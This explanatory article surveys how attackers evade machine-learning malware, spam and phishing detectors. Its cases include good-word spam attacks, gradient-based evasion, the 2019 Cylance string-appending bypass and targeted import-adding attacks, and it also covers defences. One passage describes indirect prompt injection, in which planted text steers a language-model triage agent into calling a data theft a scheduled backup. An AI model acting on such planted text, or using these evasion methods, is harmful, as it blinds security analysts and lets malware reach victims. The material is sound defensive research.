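# How attackers manipulate machine-learning threat detectors, and how the detectors are defended

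## What threat detectors output and what an attacker wants from them

A threat detector is a machine-learning model that assesses whether a file, a message, network traffic or a log is malicious. Antivirus programs, mail filters and the monitoring systems of large companies all contain such models, partly because there is so much malware. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by the antivirus company Kaspersky of 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020. The older method is to scan new files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) still describes signatures as the foundation of antivirus software, because they are fast and rarely raise false alarms. But malware authors can disguise a known program until its signature no longer matches, and a learned model can sometimes detect malware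 that no analyst has seen before.

Attackers control much of the data that a threat detector analyzes. A malware author chooses the bytes of the program, a fraudster chooses the words of the email, and an intruder's actions produce entries in the logs. Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers use that control to cause wrong outputs, and how to build detectors that resist such manipulation. Which wrong outputs are useful to an attacker depends on the outputs a detector can give and on what the surrounding product does with each.

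### One file, from download to verdict

At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a Windows user in St Petersburg downloaded a program that posed as an update to the Flash media player. The program was Bad Rabbit, a new strain of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) gives an unusually exact account of how the company's antivirus handled it. The sequence of steps is still the normal one.

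In the first step, feature extraction, software turns the file into a list of measurements. Those named in Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) include the file's size, its entropy (how random its bytes look), the number of sections it contains and partial hashes (short fingerprints of its content). Li and colleagues write this step as x = φ(z), where z is the real file and x is a list of d numbers. All the possible lists x make up the feature space, and the real files z make up the problem space, where a file has to run to do any harm. In Drebin, a detector for Android apps, every entry of x is 0 or 1. For example, one entry is 1 if the app asks for permission to send text messages, and another is 1 if it asks to read the contacts.

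A second function turns the list into a score, f(z), between 0 and 1. The score can be read as the estimated probability that the file is malicious, though Li and colleagues warn that it may need correcting first. The product labels the file "malicious" if f(z) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and "benign" otherwise. It then takes the action set for that label, which may be to block the file, quarantine it, alert somebody or let it run.

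When the Bad Rabbit ransomware reached a user's computer, the antivirus program flagged the file as suspicious and sent a description of it to Microsoft's cloud service. The models there also rated it suspicious, but not enough to block. The service then had the computer lock the file and upload it, and within seconds a neural network gave it a score of 81.6%. The ransomware was allowed to run because the default threshold for blocking was 90%, which Microsoft had chosen to avoid blocking legitimate programs.

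Meanwhile the service ran its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a program can do no damage, and recorded what it changed. A network that combined these observations with the file's features gave a score of 90.7%. Nine customers had already run the program by 11:31, when a tenth, in Ukraine, downloaded it and the service blocked it at once.

Microsoft's current documentation describes the same sequence: models on the device examine the file, the cloud checks a description of it, and the file is then uploaded for analysis, which can include running it in a sandbox. The cloud check can keep the file from opening until a result arrives, or let it open while the analysis continues.

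The first time the neural network assessed Bad Rabbit, it gave an 81.6% probability that the file was malware. The threshold for blocking was 90%, so the file was allowed to run and nine people lost their files. An attacker therefore only needs to push the detector's score below the blocking threshold, even if the file still looks likely to be malicious.

### Error rates and the choice of threshold

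Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold:

- detection rate = malicious items flagged ÷ all malicious items
- false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Researchers also call the detection rate the true positive rate, or recall. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so either figure means little without the other. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a standard detector on 2.6 million recent files. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware in a later test set at a false positive rate of 1%. They add that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

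A detector can have high overall accuracy and still raise too many false alarms. The detector in *Bytes to Threats* (2026) classified 98.35% of its test files correctly, but it flagged 253 of 13,022 harmless files, a rate of 1.94%. At that rate, a company whose staff open 10,000 new harmless files a day would get nearly 200 false alarms daily.

Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, trace the priority on avoiding false positives to antivirus software's origins on home computers. Each false alarm interrupts somebody's work and has to be sorted out by hand, and users who get too many drop the product. Vendors therefore keep false positives low first, then catch as much as they can within that limit. In a company, false alarms take up the scarce time of the analysts who read the alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company network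 and measured how many attacks each method found within a fixed number of false alarms. A set of signature rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%.

Vendors define the thresholds of deployed products in similar terms. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector in CrowdStrike's security products that looks for suspicious searches of a company's directory of users and computers. One threshold allows an average of less than one false positive per customer per day, and a second allows less than half of one. The strictest minimizes the false positive rate while keeping the detection rate at 30% or higher. A detector tuned this way may miss most of what it looks for but still be useful to a customer, because its rare alarms deserve attention.

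This priority varies with the setting. Holt and Raff give the example of a forensic investigation, where investigators already presume that malware is present, so a missed file is worse than a false alarm. They also describe government work in which analysts must assess the risk of every file. For these analysts, a score that ranks files from most to least likely malicious is more useful than a yes or no. Microsoft lets organisations choose a lower blocking threshold, and notes in its account of Bad Rabbit that such a setting could have protected the first victim.

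*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) repeats a rule from earlier work that developers should fix the threshold before deployment, at a very low false positive rate, using validation data (examples held back from training). A threshold chosen this way may still fail on unfamiliar software, even without an attack. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and it caught 99.92% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then withheld from training all the harmless programs built with one common set of Microsoft tools, and tested the network on those. It scored 18% of them above 0.999, and no threshold that kept false positives to 1% or less caught any malware.

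### The main kinds of detector

Static file classifiers judge a file without running it. Some use features that experts designed by hand. The 2025 version of EMBER, a public dataset for this task, computes 2,568 numbers per Windows program, including details of its headers, its digital signature and the text strings inside it. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on these numbers using boosted decision trees, which are hundreds of small trees of yes-or-no questions. Each tree corrects the errors of those before it, and their outputs add up to a score. Other classifiers read the bytes directly. MalConv maps each byte to a short vector, slides a set of learned filters along the sequence, keeps the strongest response of each filter and computes a score from those. Holt and Raff value this approach because the same code works on any file type and never fails on a malformed header. However,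 the harmless files used to train one of their early byte-based detectors all came from a clean installation of Windows. The detector learned to recognise harmless files by the bytes of Microsoft's copyright notice, and in its first field trial it labelled everything as malware.

Static classifiers do best on malware that resembles their training data. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first, and their own detector also did poorly on them. Its score on a measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on a test set that included these files. Part of that drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but about 2% of the second.

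Behavioural detectors watch what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts. In an antivirus product they come last, after signatures and static models have dealt with the clear cases. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that published methods detect about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when trained and tested on sandbox recordings. On recordings from customers' real computers, the same methods detected about 17% when trained on sandbox recordings and about 49% when trained on recordings from real computers. One reason is that only the hard cases reach the behavioural detector on a customer's computer. Another is that much malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, does very little, so a model trained there learns to treat short recordings as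 a sign of malware, which doesn't help it on real computers.

Network intrusion detectors read traffic or logs of it. Some learn from labelled examples of attacks, while others learn what is normal for each person, device or service and flag departures from it, such as an account that suddenly reads a hundred times its usual amount of data. CrowdStrike's directory detector does this job for only one type of query. Canale's simulation shows the limits of such a narrow view, because an attack there can leave traces in up to three layers of the infrastructure, and no single trace is enough to prove an attack. When Canale combined the same signals across the people, devices and services they concerned, detection of such attacks rose from 62% to 81% with at most ten false alarms a day.

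Spam and phishing filters judge messages and linked web pages by the words, sender, addresses and sometimes an image of the page. Their output is often more than a yes or no. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes one commercial phishing-page detector in AI 100-2 E2025, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Several models each examine a different aspect of the page's image, and pages that the system marks as uncertain go to human analysts.

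Language models are the newest addition. Most of them run after the other detectors and do triage, the first sorting of alerts or samples into those to investigate and those to close. Microsoft introduced a Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and announced its general availability later that year. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, closes the false alarms and passes the malicious ones to people. A preview version, the Security Alert Triage Agent, also handles some alerts about accounts and cloud services. Microsoft (2026) reports that it saves one American hospital network more than 200 hours of analysts' time a month.

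Other language-model agents examine the programs themselves. On a set of Windows drivers, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives a detection rate of 83% with a false positive rate of 2%. In a harder test reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), Project Ire detected only 26% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 4%. In Canale's simulation, language-model triage removed 90% of the false alarms that reached it, but it also closed the alerts for 31 to 44% of the real attacks. A model allowed to close alerts can undo a correct detection, which no earlier stage of the pipeline could do.

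### The wrong answers an attacker may want

The attacker's simplest goal is a missed detection. For example, a filter raises no alarm about an email with a fake invoice, and the attachment installs ransomware on an accountant's computer. Changing an input so that a trained detector gives the wrong answer is called an evasion attack. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists a weaker variant, confidence reduction, in which the detector's answer stays the same but its certainty drops. If the detector uses a fixed threshold, that drop can also cause a missed detection, as Bad Rabbit's score of 81.6% illustrates.

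Some attackers need a detector to give a particular wrong answer, and trying to cause it is called targeted evasion. Many detectors choose among several categories. Microsoft's 2017 models, for example, gave separate probabilities for malware, clean files and "potentially unwanted" software. The category can affect what the user sees. If someone installs a spying app on a partner's phone, a security program that labels it "parental control" may show a mild notice or none, while the label "spyware" would have triggered a warning. Aryal and colleagues rank targeted evasion as harder than evasion where any error will do, because the input has to land in one particular region of the feature space rather than just leave its original one.

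False alarms can also serve an attacker. If antivirus programs quarantine a small software company's update on customers' machines, those customers may go to a competitor. Too many alerts about harmless events can also lead a security team to ignore alerts or turn the detector off.

A detector can also fail to return a verdict. A mail scanner may run out of time while analysing an attachment and deliver the message unchecked, or a language model may decline to analyse a file because something in it resembles a forbidden request. NIST's taxonomy includes attacks that exhaust a model's time or energy, and notes that they require no knowledge of its internals. An unfinished analysis may be enough for the attacker if the product allows files to be opened before a verdict arrives. If the product blocks files until then, the attacker achieves only a delay.

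When a detector uses a language model to explain its verdicts, attackers can also target the explanation. Microsoft says its triage agent writes an explanation of each verdict, and a busy analyst may read little else. If an attacker copies a customer database at night and the explanation calls it a scheduled backup, the analyst will probably close the case, even if the original alert was correct. An attacker can try to produce such an explanation through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model will read in order to steer its answer.

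NIST groups attackers' objectives into broader categories. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a missed detection, a category the attacker chose or a misleading summary. An availability breakdown stops others from getting timely and reliable service. This includes unfinished analyses, as well as false alarms when there are enough to make the detector useless. A third objective, privacy compromise, means extracting information about the model or its training data. Attackers trying to get past a detector mostly want this information because knowing how the detector works makes it easier to fool.

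### Knowledge, feedback and timing

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they want. A 90% rate may be alarming or nearly irrelevant, depending on what the experiment allowed the attacker to do.

An attacker with white-box access knows the detector's training data, structure and settings. Few real attackers have that access, but NIST studies this case anyway because it tests a detector against the worst possible opponent. An attacker with black-box access sees only the detector's answers. Many cases fall between these two, and one that matters especially in security is an attacker who knows which features the detector computes but not what it has learned about them. For example, anybody can download the code that computes EMBER's 2,568 features. Li and colleagues conclude from the literature that knowing the feature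 set is critical when an attacker prepares an attack on one model and uses it against another.

The feedback an attacker gets after each attempt varies. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the detector's score, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the label. A score is much more useful because it shows whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same. An attacker who owns a copy of an antivirus product can at least see whether it blocks a file, while one who sends phishing emails to a company may learn only that nobody replied. An attacker without useful feedback can train a surrogate model to imitate the hidden detector, develop an attack against the surrogate, and hope it also works on the detector.

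An attacker can evade a finished detector, or poison it earlier by placing data in its training set so that it learns something wrong. A backdoor is a poisoned rule that makes the detector err only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker has to act twice, once to plant the rule and once to use it. Poisoning doesn't require a break-in, because detectors learn from files that strangers submit. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from VirusTotal, a public service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did after a month or more. An attacker can upload any file to such a service but has less control over its label, which comes from the antivirus products.

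This way of describing attackers predates the deep learning systems to which it is now mostly applied. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the field back to studies of spam filters in the mid-2000s, and complain that many surveys wrongly date its beginning to 2014, when researchers fooled image-recognition networks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed the direct predecessor of NIST's scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They sorted attacks by influence (causative attacks alter the training, exploratory ones do not), by security violation (integrity or availability) and by specificity, which runs from targeted to indiscriminate. They called an attack "targeted" if it aimed to get one particular intrusion past the detector, rather than any intrusion that would pass,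 whereas targeted evasion aims at one particular wrong answer.

Barreno and colleagues also saw that the three lines interact. Even a message as short as "Request denied" is feedback, and enough such messages let an attacker map what the detector accepts. This may take a vast number of probes if the attacker has no idea how the detector draws its boundary, but only a few if the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Barreno and colleagues therefore assumed that the algorithm is public, as is standard practice in security. If a detector keeps learning while in use, there is no clear division between before and after training, because every item it reads may affect its later answers. They expected gradual manipulation of such a detector to be hard to notice.

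## Adding harmless features until the verdict changes

Bad Rabbit got through at first because its score happened to fall below the blocking threshold. An attacker who knows something about how a detector computes its score can push the score below the threshold on purpose. The simplest way is to leave the malicious part of a program or message as it is and add material that the detector associates with harmless items. Spammers were doing this by 2004, and in 2019 two researchers used the same idea to defeat a commercial antivirus product.

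### Evasion as a search for the lowest score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg min g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the feature list of the original malicious item, and g(x) is the detector's score, which rises as an item looks more malicious. The distance d(x, x⁰) measures how far a changed list x is from the original, and d_max is the largest distance the attacker can accept. The solution x* is the changed list with the lowest score within that limit.

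The distance d represents how much the changes burden the attacker. For spam, d might count the added words, since a spammer can add only so many before the advertisement stops making sense. Researchers can raise the limit, d_max, step by step and record how much malware the detector misses at each value. A detector whose misses climb slowly is harder to evade than one that fails after five changes.

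Any score below the threshold would get an item past the detector, but the attacker looks for the lowest possible score. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender could lower the threshold slightly and catch an item that only just passes.

A toy example shows how the search works. A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose one flags any program with a score above 0 and uses this formula:

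g = 2.0a + 1.5b + 1.0c − 0.6h − 1.0

Let a, b and c be 1 if the program encrypts many files, deletes backups and contacts an unknown server, and 0 otherwise. Let h be the number of features typical of harmless software, such as a help menu or a spell checker. A piece of ransomware with all three suspicious features and no harmless ones gets these scores as its author adds harmless features:

- with none added: 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 3.5, so the detector flags it
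- with five added: 3.5 − (5 × 0.6) = 0.5, so the detector still flags it
- with six added: 3.5 − (6 × 0.6) = −0.1, so the detector lets it pass

The program that passes does the same damage as the one that scored 3.5. The attack needs six additions, so the detector withstands it only if d_max is five or lower.

Real detectors have thousands of features, so the attacker uses the gradient to choose which ones to change. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that show how fast the score changes as that feature increases. In the toy detector, the slopes are the weights: 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −0.6. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats until the score stops falling. If a step goes beyond d_max, the algorithm moves back to the edge of the permitted region.

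A linear detector's slopes are the same everywhere, so the best feature to add at the start remains the best until it reaches its maximum. A neural network's slopes change as features are added, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Most file features can also change only in whole units (a program either has a help menu or doesn't), so the algorithm picks the whole-unit change that best matches the direction of the gradient.

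Removing suspicious features would take fewer changes. In the toy example, dropping file encryption and backup deletion is enough to pass, since these two changes, rather than six, lower the score to 0.0. But ransomware that doesn't encrypt anything is useless to its author. Additions leave the original code in place, although the changed program must still run. Biggio and colleagues give the example of PDF files, where inserting a new object is easy but removing an embedded one without corrupting the file is hard. They express this with a second constraint, x⁰ ≤ x, which means that no feature may fall below its original value. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) still describes the problem in much the same way for Windows programs, as changing the verdict from malware to benign without altering what the program does.

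The attack works because a linear score lets signs of harmlessness cancel signs of malice. A program that encrypts every file on the disk is no safer for having a help menu, but the detector gives help menus a negative weight because, in its training data, harmless programs had them and malware usually didn't. That pattern lasts only as long as malware authors have no reason to add help menus. The most direct remedy is a monotone detector, whose score can never fall when features are added.

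### Spam filters and good words

The first statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began adding ordinary words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) analysed this contest as a game. The filter gains from correct verdicts and loses heavily when it blocks a legitimate email. The spammer gains from each spam message that gets through, but each word changed reduces that gain.

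They studied naive Bayes, which was the standard type of spam filter at the time. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of how often it appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate email. Words more common in spam get positive weights, and the others get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights in a message and flags it if the total exceeds a threshold, as the toy detector does.

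The spammer's best response is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message under the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. A rational spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In a later formula, Biggio and colleagues instead fix the cost and look for the lowest score.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words per message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. They then built a filter that also estimated the probability that a spammer had produced each message by disguising a different text. That filter missed 93.

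This recovery depended on generous assumptions. Each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the filter's exact weights but not that the filter had adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers had used a set of harmless words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammers switched to others. The abandoned words then looked harmless again, so the spammers went back to them.

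In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that no real attacker has perfect knowledge of a filter. They measured what a less informed spammer could achieve in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. For each method of choosing words, they estimated how many a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

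Random words from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, because spam was already full of random words. Common English words helped, but in most cases it took more than 1,000 of them. The best method that needed no access to the filter used public texts to find words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. Spammers who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed far fewer words:

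| Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The value of the extra queries depends on the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

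The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat for a spammer who could test it. It gave a few words very large weights, which improved its accuracy but also gave the spammer very effective words to add. When Lowd and Meek forced the filter to use smaller weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100% more words. A detector's accuracy in normal use therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will withstand an attack.

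Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence. Their attacks with test messages cut the spam blocked by 63% in the mildest case and by more than 99% in the worst. After they retrained both filters on messages containing the added words, the filters blocked about as much spam as before. But they tested the retrained filters with words from the same lists. They say they assume, and hope, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

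### Gradients against more complex detectors

Both of these filters were linear. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tested whether detectors of malicious PDF files would be harder to evade if they had more complicated boundaries. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and the features were counts of about 100 keywords that label the parts of a PDF. They compared neural networks with support vector machines, which draw a straight or curved boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. Every detector had a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the attacker could only add keywords.

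The attack raised the count of the most harmless-looking keyword to the maximum allowed, then moved to the next. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade the linear version. The curved version was harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much harder still.

However, the neural networks owed much of that result to a weakness in the attack. Over large regions their scores hardly changed, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attacker's objective:

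minimise g(x) − λ × (density of known harmless files around x)

The search includes a mimicry term, which favours points that resemble real harmless files, and the number λ controls how strongly it does so. The term gives the search a direction to follow even where the score is flat, and it made evasion of the neural networks far more successful. Against the linear detector, it reduced the attack's success because it led the search along a less direct path. A detector may therefore appear robust in a test only because the test used the wrong search method.

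They also illustrated the difference with handwritten digits, by altering an image of a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. The altered image barely resembled a 7 unless the attack included the mimicry term, which made it look like a mixture of the two digits. Evasion without the term moves an item away from the malicious training examples, possibly into a region with no training examples, whereas adding the term moves the item towards the harmless ones.

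Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker without access to the detector's internals. They trained a surrogate model on just 100 files labelled by the real detector, and attacks developed on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks that used the internals. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this line of research with the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors are open to evasion, although an earlier study had suggested they were not.

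The attack worked on keyword counts, and a PDF with the desired counts is easy to produce. Biggio and colleagues note that some other features are harder to reproduce. If a detector counts short overlapping sequences of bytes, for example, there may be no simple way to build a real file that matches the ideal list of numbers. As a defence, they suggest drawing the boundary tightly around the harmless examples so that anything unfamiliar counts as malicious, though they expect this to raise the false positive rate.

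### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Cylance was an antivirus company that built its business on machine learning. BlackBerry bought it in 2019 for $1.4 billion. Its main product, CylancePROTECT, also used signatures and hand-written rules, but the learned model took precedence over them. On 18 July 2019, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* described a way to get almost any malicious program past CylancePROTECT.

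The product scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless), a scale that ran opposite to the toy detector's. A neural network computed the score from about 7,000 features, many of which depended on whether certain text strings appeared in the file. A separate mechanism could override the network for a few dozen families of known programs, including an online game that Skylight later identified as Rocket League.

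The two researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, suspected that Cylance had made these exceptions after false alarms, and that the network might also have learned to favour strings from the game. To test this, they appended strings from the game's main program to malicious files and left the malicious code unchanged. The score of one version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, rose from −852 to +999.

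The method worked on all ten programs on the Center for Internet Security's list of top malware for May 2019. The researchers then tried it on 384 other malicious files. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that about 84% of these passed as harmless, and that the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the remaining files passed when the researchers added the strings several times, raising the share to 88.54%. The researchers also ran modified files on machines protected by the product, and the product did not stop them.

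Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the model might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files. Ashkenazy expected the problem to be difficult to fix because the bias was meant to reduce the false positives Cylance had been getting on games. A model that no longer favoured games might start to block them again. If that is right, the bypass was a side effect of the priority that antivirus companies give to avoiding false alarms.

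Skylight had not warned Cylance before going public, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this completely irresponsible. Three days after the disclosure, BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal. It described the technique as one that got past a single component of the product in certain circumstances. Its fix had three parts:

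- The software that extracts features now checks for signs of tampering and keeps manipulated features from affecting the score.
- The model now detects when certain features have a disproportionate influence.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

For the toy detector, these measures mean ignoring help menus when there are suspiciously many, limiting how much they can lower the score, and deleting the help-menu feature.

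On 1 August 2019, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that publishes notices about software flaws, issued *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*. The notice gives a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC doesn't explain the difference, but considers the effort low in either case. Even an unsophisticated attacker could use the method, because it doesn't require rewriting the malware.

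CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used and make similar ones harder to find. It did not expect the patch to remove the underlying weakness, because heavy reliance on a few specific details is common in machine learning. Cylance had removed the most easily manipulated features, but CERT/CC judged that those remaining "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It reasoned by analogy with neural networks that recognise faces or guide self-driving cars, which have a similar structure to Cylance's model and which researchers had already fooled. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the format of program files restricts attackers more than images do. It also thought Skylight's method for working out which features the model used would probably work against other companies' products, and it advised developers to keep using signatures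 and rules alongside machine learning.

The flaw also affected the medical equipment maker BD, which had built the software into some of its products. BD's *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT Bypass Vulnerability* warned customers that malware might be able to run on those systems.

Two months later, the evidence on the fix was mixed. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports a test that SE Labs, a company that evaluates security products, ran at BlackBerry's request. SE Labs modified common malware using Skylight's technique and some others, and the updated CylancePROTECT caught every variation. That same month, Skylight reported that its original method still worked on the home edition, but said it had no way to check the business edition. The SE Labs result supports BlackBerry's claim to have fixed this flaw in the business edition, but it has less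 bearing on CERT/CC's prediction, which was about manipulations that nobody had found yet.

### Aiming for one category

Skylight needed the product to classify the file as harmless, but not as any particular kind of harmless program. In targeted evasion, the attacker wants a specific category. Suppose a detector computes one score per category and reports the highest, and a malicious program scores 3.0 for "malware", 1.6 for "security tool" and 1.0 for "office tool". Each added feature typical of a harmless category raises that category's score by 0.5. Adding three security-tool features raises that score to 3.1 and changes the verdict. An attacker who wants the verdict "office tool" has to add five office-tool features, because four would only tie with "malware" at 3.0.

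*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted evasion of this kind on Windows programs. The dataset contained 678 pieces of malware and 3,121 harmless programs, which were divided into five classes: office, development, multimedia, security and administration tools. The features were the programs' imports, which are the Windows functions that a program asks the operating system to provide. A list of zeros and ones recorded which of the dataset's 2,713 functions each program imported. The detector, a combination of four models, chose the right class out of six for 85% of programs and recognised 87.5% of the malware.

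A second model, trained only on the harmless programs, chooses the attack's target by finding the harmless category that a given piece of malware already resembles most. The attack then needs a gradient, but two of the detector's four models consist of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and don't provide a useful one. Dautartas and colleagues therefore trained a neural network as a surrogate to reproduce the probabilities that the detector assigned to all six classes.

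A third network, the generator, then chooses the imports to add. It takes the malware's list x and the target category, and gives every possible import a number s between 0 and 1 for how useful it would be. For each import, the result is:

x̃ = x + (1 − x)s

If the malware already has the import, x is 1 and the result is 1 regardless of s, so the generator can't remove existing imports. If the import is absent, x is 0 and the result is s. The attack then adds the k imports with the highest values. During training, the generator does better when its output resembles real programs in the target category, the surrogate assigns that output to the category, and the generator proposes few additions.

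Dautartas and colleagues compared the generator with two simpler methods that added the same number of imports. One added the imports most common in the target category, and the other added random ones. The table shows the percentage of malware that the detector still recognised, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
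| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

With 20 imports chosen by the generator, 70% of the malware evaded detection, and 99% of the evading samples were classified in the intended category. Random imports made almost no difference, so the choice of imports matters much more than their number.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the intended category was always the one the malware already resembled most. When Dautartas and colleagues added 20 random imports, the detector missed about as much malware as it did without an attack, yet 84% of the missed samples still landed in the intended category. Much of the attack's apparent success at targeting a category therefore came from predicting where a sample would end up anyway. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work for someone who needs one specific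 label, such as the maker of a spying app who wants it classed as a parental control.

Each run also tested only about 100 pieces of malware, and the detection rate with 20 added imports varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The detector reported the most probable class, whereas commercial products use a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare. It used only imports, and Dautartas and colleagues acknowledge that a system that monitors a program's behavior could still catch these samples.

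This study also assumes a well-informed attacker, who knows which features the detector uses and has representative training data but can't see the detector's internal settings. In the experiment, the surrogate also learned from the detector's full probabilities, not just its verdicts. According to the study, it is an open question whether the attack would work for someone who can only submit files and see the verdicts.

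To test the attack on real products, they added 50 imports, rather than 20, to each of ten malicious files and submitted the original and modified versions to VirusTotal. The average number of antivirus engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. None of those engines was used to train the generator, so the attack appears to carry over to commercial products to some extent. But at least 12 engines flagged each modified file, well above the five that Joyce and colleagues required to label a file malicious.

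The check had no comparison group of files rebuilt with random imports. Almost any change to a known malicious file can break a signature match, so some of the drop may have been unrelated to the generator's choice of imports. The check also counted only how many engines flagged each file, so it did not test whether a commercial product would place the malware in the intended harmless category.

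## Changing a malicious file without breaking it

Adding an import to a Windows program is fairly easy, and each import matches one feature used by Dautartas and colleagues' detector. Most features don't match a single part of a program so simply. An attacker may know exactly which feature values would pass as harmless but have no program that produces them, or may build a program with the right values that crashes when it starts.

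### Why a list of numbers is not a program

Feature extraction discards most of the information in a file. Two unrelated programs can have the same size, entropy and number of text strings, so a list of features does not identify one program. Some lists describe no possible program, such as one that gives the number of imported functions as zero but marks a particular function as imported. The attacker can find a list x′ that the detector would accept, but cannot run the extraction φ backwards to get a working file z′ with φ(z′) = x′. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

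Attacks on image classifiers largely avoid the problem because an attacker can change each pixel independently, and the gradient shows how each pixel affects the score. With software, the gradient shows only how the features extracted from a file affect the score. It may show that one more permission would lower an app's score, but not how to write an app that needs that permission.

Changing a program also tends to change features that the attacker meant to leave alone. For example, a new call to an operating-system function needs valid inputs and whatever other code the function depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write the result as:

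φ(z′) = x + δ + η

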